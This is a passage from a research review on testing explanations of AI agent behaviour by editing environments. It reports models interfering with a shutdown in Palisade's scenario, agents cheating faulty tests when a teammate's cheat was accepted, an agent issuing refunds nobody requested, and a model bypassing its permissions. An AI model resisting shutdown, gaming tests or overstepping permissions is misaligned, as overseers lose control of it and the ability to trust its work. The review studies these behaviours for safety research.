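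The experiments also don't settle whether the channels only record where the cheese is or also help make the agent go there. Some results favour the first possibility. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top right. In another test, the researchers calculated how the layer's activity changes when cheese is added to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there, but adding the change a second time didn't make it more likely to go there.

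### Verdicts on CoinRun, the mazes and the robot arm

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A CoinRun network detects buzzsaws through one feature (Hilton and colleagues) | Removing the feature had a specific effect, but only 39% as large as hiding the buzzsaws | Partly survives |
| CoinRun networks detect coins | Clear feature in ordinary levels; disputed analysis after the coin moved; no sign of the coin in a late layer of another agent | Undecided |
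| CoinRun networks value coins | The coin made no discernible difference to Langosco and colleagues' agent; nobody made the same comparison for Hilton's | Fails for the first agent; untested for the second |
| CoinRun agents pursue coins | Both agents ran past moved coins | Fails |
| A CoinRun agent heads for the end wall, as value maps might suggest | It ran through a permeable wall in 114 of 114 runs | Fails |
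| Maze agents follow colour and not shape (Langosco and colleagues) | The red line was often invisible; in a fairer test, many agents chose a green line over a yellow gem | Partly survives |
| A robot arm replays movements to memorised places (Grant and colleagues) | It did so with inserted activations, which carried the old position; without them it went to the moved object | Fails for ordinary behaviour in this test |
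| Eleven channels carry the position of the cheese and affect where the agent goes (Mini and colleagues) | Replacing or editing them redirected the agent, but moving the cheese had a stronger effect | Survives as a partial account |

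## Language-model agents: editing instructions, web pages and tool results

The environment of a language-model agent is mostly text: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, files, web pages, the results of tool calls and, increasingly, the work and messages of other agents. A researcher can change any of these in seconds, without rewriting a game or overwriting the game's memory. But changing a single sentence can easily change several things at once. For example, if a researcher tells an agent that its colleague's work was rejected, the agent also learns that somebody is checking.

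### Building a matched pair

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, describe a customer-service agent that issues a refund nobody requested when a customer asks about a late parcel. The agent's memory contains a record of earlier refunds that earned high ratings, which may have prompted the new refund.

To test this, a researcher would build a matched pair, two copies of the scenario that differ only in whether the earlier refunds earned poor ratings. A third copy, with a change of similar length to an unrelated record, would serve as a control edit. The researcher would then run every version from the start many times. Rerunning only the last step would take less compute, but if the agent has already written "customers like refunds" in its notes, editing the original record won't change that note.

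The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same action. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another version it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. An agent that picks option 2 both times produces the same token but behaves in opposite ways. Pona and colleagues therefore label each action by its meaning, for example as cautious or courageous, and reason about the labels. In the parcel case, the label could be whether the customer got a refund.

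Labels need checking too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used a program to flag possible cheating in submitted code. Language models that weren't told which condition the code came from then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. In the first experiment, only 78% of the program's flags were correct, but after a revision at least 99% were.

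### Finding the step, then the sentence

An agent's history can run to many thousands of words, so Qian and colleagues compute attributions in two stages. They first split the history into components C₁, C₂, …, each of which is one observation or one action. They show these to the model one at a time and calculate, after each, the log probability of the action a that the agent eventually took:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

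A component's score is the gain in ψ when it appears, gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁. Suppose the action has a probability of 0.01 after the user's request, 0.02 after the agent's first thought, 0.40 after a tool result and 0.50 after a second thought. The gains are 0.69, 3.00 and 0.22, so the tool result gets most of the credit. The scores depend on the order of the components, so if two tool results contain the same information, the first gets the gain and the second gets almost nothing.

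The second stage scores each sentence s within an influential component. With C as the history up to and including that component, Qian and colleagues add two quantities:

Drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C)

Drop measures whether the sentence is necessary and Hold whether it is sufficient. When they are added, the terms for the full history cancel:

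Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s)

The score compares how strongly the sentence alone supports the action with how strongly everything except the sentence supports it. This helps detect redundant cues, which deletion alone can miss, because the score still counts the support each sentence provides by itself.

In one case studied by Qian and colleagues, the agent is a financial assistant with instructions to be extremely frugal. The user ignores its advice and buys an expensive laptop, then reports that the laptop helped earn $800. When the user asks about a $1,000 office chair, the agent recommends it. The highest-scoring component was the user's report about the laptop, and the highest-scoring sentence was the one about the $800. Qian and colleagues conclude that one past success drove the recommendation.

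They checked the method on eight runs they had designed themselves, all with Llama-3.1-70B. Five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each final action, and only sentences that all five had marked counted as correct. The top-scoring sentence was correct 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% when they scored sentences by deletion alone. These figures equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference is probably two cases. At least one of the top three sentences was always correct, but this is easy to achieve if a component has only a few sentences.

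The annotators were guessing about the model, though, so agreement with them mainly shows that the attributions are plausible. A person reading the chair conversation would also pick out the $800. The model might have recommended the chair anyway, because people who work at desks need good chairs. A researcher could test this by changing the story so that the laptop lost money and having the agent answer again. If the attribution is right, the agent should then advise against the chair more often. Qian and colleagues did not report any such reruns.

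A rerun would also avoid two limitations of the scores. The scores measure the probability of the exact words the agent used, although an agent can recommend a chair in many different ways. They also treat the final action as if it came straight after the component, leaving out the steps in between.

### Why deletion is a poor check on deletion

The usual way to check an attribution is to remove whatever scored highest, but this is partly circular if the scores themselves come from deletion. Suppose that deleting one sentence lowers the probability of an action from 0.50 to 0.05, and that this is the largest drop for any sentence, so the sentence ranks first. Deleting it again to validate the ranking repeats the same calculation and produces the same drop.

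The check can still be informative if the researcher deletes several sentences together, since the effects of single deletions don't always add up to the combined effect. It is less useful for comparing methods, because a deletion test favors methods based on deletion over those based on gradients or attention. If the gaps left by deleted text disrupt the model's output, the attribution and the test will both contain the same error.

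Qian and colleagues avoided this circularity by using human annotators, but as a result they measured plausibility. Rewriting the sentence and rerunning the agent avoids both problems. The deletion score doesn't show in advance what the agent will do when the $800 gain is changed to a loss.

### Attribution compared with reading the record of a run

Another way to explain an agent's failure is to read its trace, the log of its actions, tool calls and results. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared this with attribution. They collected 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent and had a language model, GPT-5, check each trace for six kinds of fault without telling it whether the run had succeeded. The fault most strongly associated with failure was losing track of the state of the task, for example by working from outdated information. GPT-5 flagged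 it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs flagged for this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the other runs.

For attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the six flags, then used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to score each flag's contribution to the prediction. The scores ranked the flags sensibly overall but could not show where a particular run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that agents need explanations based on traces. However, SHAP explained the statistical model, not the agent, and it could not have located a mistake within a run because the only inputs were six yes-or-no flags for the whole run. Qian and colleagues' method scores individual steps, so it would be a fairer comparison.

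The evidence from the traces is also only a correlation, since harder tasks might cause both confusion and failure. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones (although the paper elsewhere counts 28 successes). A chi-squared test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.014, which is above the Bonferroni threshold for six flags, 0.05/6 ≈ 0.008. To test the explanation, a researcher could pause a run when the agent loses track, duplicate it, add an accurate summary of the booking to one copy, and compare how often the two copies succeed.

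### Shutdown: survival or unclear instructions?

Most explanations that researchers have tested by editing a language-model agent's environment did not come from attribution. One of the best-known explanations is about a scenario from Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems. A model works through a series of maths problems and learns partway through that requesting the next one will shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown to carry on.

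To some observers, this looked like a drive to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, drew a different explanation from the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. The model seemed unsure whether the user's request to finish the problems or the shutdown should come first. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this explanation by rerunning a similar scenario 1,000 times in each of several versions.

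| Version | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say that a shutdown may come and to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions also say that this takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

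Gemini's 7% counts only the runs in which it complied immediately. Any other response counted as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the other 93% of runs weren't necessarily sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

The improved compliance under clearer instructions is weaker evidence against a survival drive than it seems. A model that slightly preferred to keep running, but cared more about explicit orders, would also have complied. The new instructions also explained what to do, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, thinking this was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that explanation.

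The last version is more informative because it adds no order of precedence and only moves the shutdown to a point where it no longer interferes with the task. A model trying to survive should still resist, but one trying to finish its work has no reason to. All three models complied every time.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed that models have a general survival drive, and agreed that something like a drive to complete tasks was largely responsible. But it disputed that unclear instructions fully explained the resistance. In its own tests, some models still sometimes resisted after explicit instructions about priority, including the wording that had worked for DeepMind. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the developer's prompt made resistance more common, which ambiguity alone doesn't explain. Palisade also pointed out that enough searching can turn up a prompt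 that removes almost any behaviour, so a single successful prompt doesn't reveal the cause.

The two sides also disagree about how reassuring the result should be. Nanda is less worried by a goal that comes from the user's instructions, because developers can add constraints to it. Critics answer that a model is already reasoning in the way they fear if it works out for itself that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. Rewording the scenario cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same behaviour in it.

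### Did the models think it was a test?

Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve, which might also explain its resistance. A language model that classified the reasoning found this suspicion in 33% of the runs in which Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of the much rarer failures after a warning. There was no corresponding figure for runs in which Gemini complied, so these numbers can't show that the suspicion made resistance more likely.

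One cue listed in Gemini's output was how easy the maths problems were. Palisade had tested this cue by replacing the problems with harder ones, and resistance hardly changed. This counts against easy problems having caused the behaviour by making the scene look like a test. The scene could still have looked like a test for other reasons and caused the behaviour that way, because the harder version kept other artificial features, such as a shutdown suddenly announced in the middle of a quiz.

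A better test would remove several of these cues together and check that the models then mentioned tests less often. Otherwise, unchanged behaviour could mean that the edit had failed to make the scene more convincing. The test would also have to keep the stakes the same, since a realistic office scenario gives a model more reasons to act than a maths quiz does. DeepMind's results already show that suspicion alone is not enough to cause the behaviour, because Gemini complied every time in the scenario with clearer instructions, which looked just as artificial.

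### Moving products around a shop

Shopping agents are easier to test because a web page has many parts that a researcher can vary independently. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags. The agent saw the page and chose one product. The researchers tested their own explanations of its choices, such as "the agent favours products near the top".

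They analysed the choices with a model in which each product j has a utility Uⱼ, the sum of separate contributions from its row, column, tags, price, rating and so on. The probability of choosing it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ), summed over all eight products

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 and being in the second column adds 0.557, relative to the bottom right corner. A product in the top row and second column is so e^1.781 ≈ 5.9 times as likely to be chosen as an identical one in the corner. The first two rows of the table show the same calculation for a page of eight identical products, where an agent with no position preference would choose each 12.5% of the time. The last two rows show the effect of a tag on a product that would otherwise have a 10% chance of being chosen.

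| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position | Top row, second column: 27% | Top row, first column: 37% | Top row, third column: 20% |
| Worst position | Bottom row, first column: 3% | Bottom row, third column: 4% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Positions were assigned at random, so better products can't explain the top row's advantage. The layout of the image could, so Allouah and colleagues also gave the agents the same kind of information as a plain text list. The agents still favoured particular positions in the list.

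They then told the agents to ignore position, and the effect remained largely unchanged. An agent can therefore keep using a cue after being told to ignore it. A researcher who had used only the instruction as a test might have taken the unchanged choices as evidence that position had never mattered.

The results show that position and tags affect what these agents buy, but not why. Agents may avoid sponsored products because they distrust advertising, as Allouah and colleagues suggest, or because the word "sponsored" appeared next to poor products in their training data. The findings also go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

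### A teammate's cheat: permission or method?

Vaid studied when agents cheat on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct solution that failed the test, or report the fault. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

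Vaid proposes that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. The idea came from research on how people respond to social norms, and it fitted the agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Agents may instead copy the teammate's code simply because it shows them how to pass the test. Vaid planned each experiment and predicted the range of results in advance. The main comparisons kept the cheat identical and changed only its label. Agents were far more likely to copy the cheat when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", when an audit had reversed the acceptance, or when it had no label.

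Conditions from three of the experiments, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna, make it possible to look at the cheat and the signs of acceptance separately:

| | No sign of acceptance | Signs of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat to copy | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Teammate's cheat visible | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways. For example, the 30 cheaters in the top row worked alone, while the agents beside them worked in teams. But the differences in cheating are large, and they suggest that both explanations are partly right. Agents cheated more when they learned what the system would accept, even when they had no cheat to copy, and they also cheated more after seeing a cheat that nobody had approved.

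It's less clear that the signs of acceptance work as permission. In the "no cheat" condition, the only sign was a sentence saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. An agent could read this as permission, or just as information about how to succeed. In the audit experiment, adding the line "this acceptance was reversed after an audit, and K2 was penalized" to the record reduced copying from 96% to 68%, but the agents may have responded to the penalty for K2, the teammate, rather than the loss of approval. Vaid could separate the two by reversing the acceptance without penalizing anyone.

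Rejection did not stop the cheating either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. This would be hard to explain if the agents needed permission, but it makes sense if they learned how to cheat from the code.

The source of the planted code also mattered. In one experiment, agents copied cheats in 48 of 84 runs when other agents had written them, but in only 11 of 84 when the researchers had. Testing only the researchers' examples might have suggested that cheating hardly spreads. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it encountered an accepted cheat.

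The agents' stated reasons add little to this evidence, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested the link between reasoning and answers by replacing an agent's first reasoning step with one that contradicted it, then letting the agent continue. In 30 traces, the final answer stayed essentially the same about 77% of the time. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning theatre, but an unchanged answer doesn't show that the agent ignored its reasoning, because it may have noticed the false step and corrected it. The test also edits what the agent writes rather than its environment, so it can't identify which outside cue the agent responded to.

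### Telling a Diplomacy agent what to do

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, form alliances and fight over a map of Europe. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play the game and studied how its behaviour changed. They gave transcripts of its games to a different model, Gemma, and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that became more or less common during training, and had a language model group and describe them. The hypotheses included "it divides the map into your area and my area" and "it adopts the manner of Napoleon".

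These features describe how Gemma represents the text of the games, so they don't identify what caused the agent's decisions. They can show that the agent began to talk like Napoleon, but not that this helped it win.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the behaviours were useful by adding ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained agent, which then played as France. Its average score rose about 14%, from 38.20 without the hypotheses to 43.65 with them. They report ten games in each condition and a t-statistic of 2.91, with p = 0.006. The t-statistic and p-value fit the published averages and standard deviations only if each condition had 20 games. With ten, t would be about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

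Even if the improvement is real, it shows that the ten suggestions together help an untrained agent. One of them might have produced the whole improvement, or any ten sensible pieces of advice might have helped as much. A control group given equally long advice from another source would have tested the second possibility. The experiment also doesn't show why the trained agent plays as it does, because that agent took no part in it.

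Editing the game could test whether the trained agent succeeds because other players accept its offers to divide the map. A researcher could replace those players with ones that ignore such offers but otherwise play equally well. If the offers explain the agent's success, its advantage should shrink. If it keeps its lead, the offers are a habit it picked up in training, not the reason for its success.

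In another part of the study, a hypothesis's appeal poorly predicted its usefulness. Three experts gave slightly higher helpfulness ratings to hypotheses that a language model wrote from summaries of the games than to the grouped features. But when AI judges decided which of two short passages came from later in training, only 3 of the 14 summary-based hypotheses significantly improved their accuracy, compared with 26 of 29 for the grouped features. The short passages probably put the summary-based hypotheses at a disadvantage, since many described strategies that take a whole game to unfold. People did worse than the AI judges with some of the feature-based hypotheses, and one about switching to foreign languages lowered human accuracy by 28 percentage points.

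### Verdicts on language-model agents

| Explanation | Where it came from | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past success led a financial assistant to recommend an expensive chair (Qian and colleagues) | Attribution | Annotators' choices mostly matched the method's top sentences; no rerun with an edited story | Untested |
| Airline agents fail because they lose track of the task (Chaduvula and colleagues) | An AI judge reading traces | Correlation in 50 runs; no edit | Untested |
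| Models resist shutdown in order to survive | Observers | Three models complied every time once the shutdown came after the task | Fails as the main cause in this scenario |
| Models resist shutdown because their instructions are unclear | The model's own reasoning | Clearer instructions brought full compliance at DeepMind but not in all of Palisade's tests | Partly survives |
| Models resist shutdown because the scene looks like a test | The model's own reasoning | Harder problems made almost no difference; other cues remained | Fails for easy problems; otherwise untested |
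| Shopping agents favour certain positions and tags (Allouah and colleagues) | The researchers | Random changes to the page had large effects, which differed between models | Survives |
| Agents copy an accepted cheat because acceptance is permission (Vaid) | Social theory and the agents' own reasoning | Labels changed the rate of copying, but many agents copied rejected or unlabelled cheats | Partly survives |
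| Ten behaviours learned in training help a Diplomacy agent to win (Yan and colleagues) | Features of another model that read the games | An untrained agent scored higher when told to use them; nobody changed the game | Untested for the trained agent |

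## Do interpretability tools predict the result of an edit?

Most of the edits described so far tested one explanation of one model. To find out whether an interpretability tool is useful more generally, researchers need many edits with known results. They can then check whether someone with the tool predicts those results better than someone without it. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published such a test in *Would this change your answer?*.

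### How CHIVE finds and tests explanations

The edits come from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline in which AI models do nearly all the work. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. For the test of tools, there were 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. This question stays fixed from then on.
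3. An investigator agent thinks of possible causes and runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects another 30 responses, and a separate model applies the fixed question to each response to get the new rate.
4. An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. The researchers average five such scores and keep the investigation if the result is at least 8 out of 10.

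In one case the target was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user asked it to explain an animation script that contained the function

randomNum(max, min) = ⌊random × max⌋ + min

where "random" is at least 0 and less than 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded part runs from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma usually went through these steps correctly and then gave the range as 2 to 9. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The investigator tried many other edits:

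| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only max, to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only min, to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two parameters do | 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |

The investigator concluded that names suggesting the two ends of a range override Gemma's arithmetic. The results fit this well. Either name alone has little effect, another pair of range-like names brings back much of the error, and a control edit that removes the surrounding code changes almost nothing.

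However, the investigator was too quick to reject the rival explanation that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to seem helpful. It listed this explanation as refuted, even though asking Gemma to point out bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they score tools only against the measured results of the edits.

### Few of the transcripts involve agents

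About 9% of the prompts come from collections of agent transcripts, which include tool calls or a developer's system prompt. The rest are ordinary chats. For both, the researchers measure only the model's next response, up to 500 tokens long, so an edit's effects can't build up over a rollout.

Some of the behaviours would still matter in an agent. One model made up a file name for a tool call because its system prompt told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file name was missing.

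The results for tools aren't broken down by type of transcript. If agent transcripts passed the later filters at the same rate as chats, they supplied about 110 of the 1,294 claims in the main test, too few to detect a modest benefit from the tools. The test is therefore good evidence about explaining single responses but only indirect evidence about explaining agents that act over many steps.

### Three tools that read activations

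Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools that had helped in earlier work. All three turn a language model's activations into text that a person or another AI model can read.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The user picks a stretch of the transcript and asks something like "What does the model think this function does?"

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the target model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy turns an activation h into a text description, and the other turns the description back into an activation ĥ. They train both copies together to make ĥ as close to h as possible. A description that loses important information should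 make h hard to rebuild. But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a description can help rebuild h without identifying what caused the model's behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the Diplomacy hypotheses, approximates each activation as a weighted sum of fixed patterns,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, the d's are the patterns and nearly all of the weights f are zero. Each pattern is a "feature", and an AI model labels it after looking at text that activates it strongly.

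### No better than reading the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues took up to four claims from each investigation, each of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15, and left out claims where the change fell in between. The gap matters because two rates based on 30 responses each can easily differ by 20 points through chance. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had thought each edit worth trying.

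They then removed claims if the mechanism was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result did not recur when another agent repeated the edit. For Gemma, this reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of the three tools up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would mean running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

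The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for Gemma with three predictors.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
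| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse.

The accuracy results are similar. With only the transcript, Opus judged about 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of about 73.5%. With the natural-language autoencoder, it judged 63% and 81% correctly, or about 71.5% overall. The tool changed many answers, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". The published counts of changed answers imply that accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point with the activation oracle and 2 with the sparse autoencoder.

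The tools might have shown no benefit because the predictor used them badly, so the researchers tried other ways of using them. They varied the number of tool calls and how much of the transcript each call covered. For short transcripts, they gave Opus the autoencoder's description of every token. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. They also repeated the test on a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and on all 4,433 of the original Gemma claims. None of these attempts produced a benefit.

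One possible reason the tools didn't help is that the transcript had already revealed everything there was to know. To check, the researchers looked separately at the claims about the reasoning version of Qwen for which the transcript-only predictor was unsure, giving a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The tools didn't help with these claims either. Nobody knows the best score a predictor could achieve, though, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

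### The tools described the parts but not the link

The outputs almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they rarely stated that one caused the other. An AI judge examined the autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of them (0.6%). The share rose to 1.2% when the judge read the descriptions of every token instead of only those the predictor had chosen.

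Weaker clues were more common. A judge who didn't know which claims were true found some support in the output for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

In one case, reasonable descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore lowered its probability that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

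The tool helped in another case. Gemma had wrongly explained a scrap of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor at first attributed this mistake to the surrounding code, but the autoencoder's descriptions kept repeating the same phrase about optimisation and never mentioned the context. The predictor then raised its estimate of the probability that the mistake would persist without the surrounding code from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma repeated the mistake when it was given the scrap alone.

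### Why the tools do better at finding hidden quirks

These results seem to conflict with earlier successes. In an "auditing game", researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and see whether an investigator can discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that investigators with their autoencoder audited a deliberately misaligned model better than those without it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that even individual neurons can help with hidden behaviours in models that have had extra training.

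But an auditing game is an easier test of a tool in one important respect. A model trained to keep a secret word often represents that word even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so the investigator can look for concepts that don't belong there. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually in the prompt along with many other possible causes, so the investigator can't identify it by looking for something out of place. A tool's success in auditing games therefore gives little reason to expect that it will find the cause in CHIVE's cases.

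In a post about the study, the researchers say that the behaviours they studied are also simpler than those in system cards, which are developers' reports on new models. CHIVE mostly finds coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, while a system card might examine a model that writes code to fool a grader. Such a model may have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing, which a tool could detect. That is a reason for optimism, but it hasn't been tested, and the researchers don't find failure on simple cases encouraging.

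Some claims also can't be tested by an edit that changes only the relevant factor. According to one system card, a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". To test this, a researcher would have to make the bypass seem illegitimate without changing anything else. Adding a rule against it would also give the model a new instruction, which it might obey whatever it had thought before. Detecting the belief might be useful even without a causal test. But the claim reassures readers only because it suggests that the model would have respected its permissions if it had seen the bypass as illegitimate, which is a prediction about an edit. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on interpretability tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what an investigator could have learned from the transcript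 alone.

Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) nevertheless said in December that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because transcripts may become less informative. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, the transcript-only predictor will become easier to beat, even without better interpretability tools.

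### Are the tools for generating hypotheses?

Defenders of these tools often argue that they should be expected only to suggest explanations, not to identify the right one, and that researchers should then test the suggestions by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this, checking their case studies with independent methods that included changes to the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools were needed even for this. They described the behaviour in four of those case studies to two older Claude models, both trained before the autoencoder paper came out, and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. The last two columns show how often the published cause was among the first three guesses.

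| Behaviour | Cause found with the autoencoder | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training data in which only the prompts had been translated | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result and gives the right answer | It had already worked out the answer itself | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It chooses a possible rhyme before starting the second line | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
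| Keeps giving a wrong answer after reasoning its way to the right one | It had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

These results weaken the defence considerably. If a model can put the right cause among its first three guesses, the hard part is choosing between them, and the tools didn't help with that. However, four cases can't show that tools never produce a surprising hypothesis, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have left hints in them.

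The defence is stronger when there is no particular behaviour to explain. For example, a tool can scan thousands of transcripts for signs of concealment and flag a few that a person would never have read. CHIVE did not test this use.

When a researcher can run the edit, that is usually better than predicting its result. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the target.

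### Checking explanations of a game-playing agent

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence about agents in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They trained three agents to play Crafter, an open-world game of gathering resources and making tools. One agent learned to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. A language model then answered questions about the agents' choices using four explanation tools, including the attribution method SHAP and an editor for the game state.

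In the researchers' own method, called FAX, the language model treats its first answer as a draft. It splits the draft into separate claims, identifies those with weak support, and tests each one with up to three calls to tools that run the agent. If one claim is that the agent made a pickaxe to mine iron, the model can remove the iron and see whether the agent still makes a pickaxe. The model then deletes or rewrites any claim the test refutes.

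Another language model used each explanation to write five predictions. Each prediction described a change to the game state and the action the agent should then take. The researchers made each change, ran the agent and scored the explanation by the number of correct predictions.

| How the explanation was produced | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown as a dashboard | 20% |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 17% |
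| Same, but told to reflect on its draft | 18% |
| Same, but testing its claims on the agent (FAX) | 46% |

AI judges rated the unchecked explanations just as fluent and informative as those from FAX. Asking the model to think again made almost no difference, so the improvement came from testing the claims on the agent.

The comparison favours FAX somewhat, because its explanations can include the result of an edit very similar to one in the test. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that an explanation describing a few simple, tested behaviours may lead to easier predictions. Even so, more than half the predictions were wrong after the checks. The score covers only the agent's next action, in 41 scenarios.

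### Can models explain themselves?

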